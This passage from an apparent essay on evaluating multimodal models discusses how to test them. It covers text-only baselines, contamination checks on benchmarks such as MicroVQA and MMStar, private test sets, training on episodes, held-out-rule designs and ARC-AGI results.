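| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 39.1 |
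| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 72.8 |

Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. By these counts, the gain was a few points larger for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The rest of the table supports the main finding. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM offer five options, so guessing would score 20%, and all three models scored far higher than that without the images.

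The last column shows the result of B-Clean, a filter that removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without its image. It removed 74% to 77% of the questions. Much of that is due to chance, because three models guessing independently among five options would together remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

The filter also biases the remaining questions. It keeps those that every model answered wrongly without the image, so a model that gives the same answer when it sees the image will be wrong again. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the guessing rate. Asadi and colleagues caution that the filtered scores are only valid for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Even those comparisons are uncertain, since the two changes in ranking that they found rest on gaps of one and two points over about 500 questions.

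GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without notice. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the notice in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. A tester who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how much the model can answer without the image.

None of this establishes that the items were in the training data. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model of three billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On held-out questions it beat all the commercial multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Leaked test items are unlikely to explain these scores, because the base model came out a year before the benchmark. Training on other questions of the same kind, and on the clues in their wording, was enough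 to produce them.

Comparing individual answers gives more detail than comparing totals. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels a reply as mirage-like by comparing it with the model's reply to the same question without the image. The label is a proxy, because a model can use the image and still give the same answer it would have given without it.

### Redrawing the picture

Withholding the image can also miss memorised items. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, tested detection methods on models that they had contaminated on purpose. They trained two open-weight models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, directly on two benchmarks for one, two or three passes through the data. They then compared several checks with a new one, which works as follows:

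1. Pick a different option at random as the new correct answer, for instance a speed limit of 45 instead of 35.
2. Have a language model describe the picture as it would look if that answer were correct.
3. Use an image generator to redraw the picture from the description, keeping the outlines of the original.
4. Discard redrawn items that have no clear answer.
5. Compare accuracy on the original and redrawn versions.

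A model that memorised the old answer should do worse on the redrawn items, while a clean one should do about as well or better. The table shows some results on MMStar, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pictures. "Contaminated" means standard fine-tuning for three passes.

| Model | Original (%) | Redrawn (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
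| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |

The check flagged all 12 contaminated models on this benchmark. Rotating the answer options and requiring a correct answer in every order missed three of them. Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA.

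Testing without images failed to detect contamination in the version of LLaVA in the table. Three training passes through the test had raised the contaminated model's score with images by 13 points, but without images it scored 8.7%, compared with 19.4% for the clean model. Training had probably tied its answers to the images, so it couldn't recall the answers from the questions alone. A low score without images therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

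Redrawing can miss contamination if it makes the items easier. The clean LLaVA gained 31.5 points because the redrawn items were much easier, for example when the generator enlarged a small sign. A slightly contaminated model might gain only 10 points, and a tester who looks only for a fall would pass it. Park and colleagues also trained a model for one pass on 665,000 ordinary examples mixed with RealWorldQA, the other benchmark. It scored 51.8% on the originals and 50.0% on the redrawn items, a difference of eight questions out of 440, while the clean model scored 52.1% and 56.4%. The exposure had not inflated the original score, so a contaminated model's score isn't always misleading.

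The redrawn picture also has to be as ordinary as the original. If the generator gives a peacock a third leg, a clean model may answer "two" because of its training prior, and the tester would wrongly flag it as contaminated. Real photographs avoid some of these problems. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on one half of NaturalBench, which contains pairs of similar photographs with different answers. After three passes, it scored 98.6% on the half it had seen and 53.1% on the other. The clean model scored about 66% on both.

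Rewording the question is a weaker check, since a model that remembers the picture may not need the exact words. When Park and colleagues contaminated models with paraphrased questions, most of the models still did better than the clean model on the original wording, and redrawn pictures again revealed the contamination.

Researchers can run more checks if they have access to a model's token probabilities. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) used four detectors to audit four open models on three medical benchmarks. One detector searches 1.85 million figures from medical papers for near-copies of the test images. Another checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's published order than to a shuffled one, which it should not do unless it was trained on the file. The researchers report that some detectors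 failed control tests, so a tester should first try any such method on a model whose exposure to the test data is known.

### Generated, recent and private items

Testing on new items avoids the question of whether old ones leaked. A program such as the one behind *TwinICL* can produce rows of shapes that nobody has published. But the shapes and the rules stay the same, so a model trained on the program's output has met the task, even if it hasn't seen the test items. Once the code is public, a developer can generate as many training episodes as they like.

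Items dated after the training cutoff, such as TrueMICL's stills from recent films, protect against leaked pictures for one generation of models. But the stated cutoff may not cover later rounds of training, and a picture uploaded this year may show something much older. For example, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested models on 25 public puzzle games that were released before the models. The paper hid the games' names but acknowledges that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

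Private test sets offer the best protection against leaked items, but outsiders can't inspect them. They are also hard to keep private when the model runs on its developer's computers, because every test sends the questions there. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, therefore keep two hidden sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the semi-private set has already been sent through commercial services and carries some risk of leakage. The organisers use the fully private set for final competition scores. Frontier models that run only on their developers' servers can't be tested on it without exposing it, so the strongest models are tested on the less protected questions.

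### Training on episodes

Some developers deliberately train models on episodes. Otter and MMICL, both from 2023, learned from prompts that accompany the question with related examples or several interleaved pictures. SymDPO, from 2024, replaces the answers in the demonstrations with meaningless symbols and trains the model to prefer the symbol that fits the query. The aim is to make the model use the demonstration pictures, which it needs to work out what each symbol stands for.

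There is a good case that this teaches a model how to learn. If each episode assigns two symbols to two kinds of object at random, remembering every earlier episode gives the model only 50% accuracy on the next one. It can improve only by getting better at reading the demonstrations. The model that Shabtay and colleagues trained on hidden rules is consistent with this, since it improved at clock math without training on clocks.

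These episodes can be seen as rehearsal because the procedure can stay the same even though the symbols change each time. The model can find the demonstration picture most like the query and copy its symbol. A model that has practised this will do well on invented names, but the practice won't help it with clock math, where the answer to the query may not appear in any demonstration.

Training on a wider range of tasks can still amount to rehearsing for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate puzzles of a known kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of these puzzles would cover the possibilities so densely that the model would have little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes this has happened with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended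 it.

### A test with held-out rules

Both accounts predict high scores on rules that the model practised, so a tester has to keep some rules out of training. Let R be the set of rules in the training episodes. A model that has only rehearsed them uses the demonstrations S to choose among them:

p(y | x, S) = Σ_{r ∈ R} p(y | x, r) · p(r | S)

Here x is the query and y is an answer. A held-out rule is not in R, so it gets no weight, however clearly the demonstrations show it. A model that has learned to learn should be able to use the rule.

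In the example with pictures of blue and red dots, a model might be trained to add the two numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, or report the larger. The tester leaves multiplication out of training and then gives two examples of it: five blue dots and two red ones with the answer 10, and three blue and two red with the answer 6. The query has four blue dots and three red. The correct answer is 12, while the practised rules give 7, 1 and 4. Wrong answers that cluster on those three numbers suggest that the model is reusing rules from training.

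Multiplication may be harder than the other rules, so the test needs a crossover. The tester trains one copy of the model on half of the rules and a second copy on the other half, then tests both on all of them, so that each rule is practised by one copy and held out from the other. If demonstrations add 50 points on practised rules and 45 on held-out ones, the training taught something general, but if they add 50 and 5, the model mostly learned the specific rules it practised. If they add 50 and 25, the tester would need to look at which held-out rules succeeded, as some may be combinations of practised ones.

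A rule held out of episode training may still be familiar to the model. Every current model was exposed to multiplication long before its episode training, so success with it shows that the model can apply a known operation to a new kind of puzzle. An arbitrary rule, such as "twice the blue dots plus the red ones, minus one", is a more demanding test because the model is less likely to have learned it already.

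The existing studies come close to this test but don't complete it. Shabtay and colleagues held out the clocks, but their training pictures included triangles with numbers, whose rules may have involved the same arithmetic. The model Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained for *UniICL* got better at plain operator induction but worse at the interleaved variant, which suggests that its skill depends partly on the format.

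### A new rule for every puzzle

Some benchmarks hold out rules by design. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task has its own rule. The solver usually sees about three pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and the output the rule produces. It then has two attempts to draw the output for a new input. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task without training.

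People see the grids as pictures, but language models usually get them as text, with each colour written as a digit. ARC scores are therefore evidence about how well the models infer rules from symbols, but provide little evidence about vision.

When the ARC organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's colour code. Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC data was well represented in its training. They can't say how much this helped, and the colour match doesn't show that any private task leaked.

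ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to learn by playing what the controls do and how to win. The designers consider two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate programs take 400 and 600 lines and a joint one takes 450, the games are too alike. This test is useful for anyone writing hidden rules because it measures overlap between the rules, not the pictures.

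In March, the best AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% in ARC Prize's official results. Scores depend heavily on how a model carries its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard set-up keeps only the notes the model writes, while a provider's adapter also preserves its internal reasoning. The table gives the official scores and, in the last column, the standard-set-up scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported from the December announcement.

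| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, official results (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 100.0 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

The official figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from runs with an adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in games from the semi-private set.

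These scores can't come only from recalling published games, but how much they come from practice on similar ones is unknown. Results from earlier in the year don't settle the question. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, whose format dates from 2019, but 7.8% on the new games. The gap could reflect less practice with the new format, but the games also require exploration, which the ARC-AGI-2 grids don't.

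The competition for systems that run offline gives stronger evidence that high scores don't come from leaked items. The winning entry solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry that used an open model to write and test programs for each task and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. A program that reproduces every demonstration pair is good evidence that the system found a rule in the prompt, however much practice it had beforehand.

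Bongard problems come closer to a visual test. Each puzzle shows two groups of simple drawings, and the solver must say what distinguishes them, for example that one group contains only triangles. The format dates from 1970, and the original problems and their solutions have been public for decades, so a model can answer from memory. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) tests separately whether models can find the rule and whether they can sort the pictures when given the rule. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025) expresses Bongard concepts in real-world images, so the pictures are new, but a model may already know the concepts.

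A tester can apply the design on a small scale by writing 20 rules after a model's release, using each in only one round of testing and keeping them off the web. The number of rules limits the precision, because more queries about a rule show only whether the model learned that rule. If a model learns 12 of the 20 rules, the standard error of that 60% is about 11 percentage points, however many queries each rule has.
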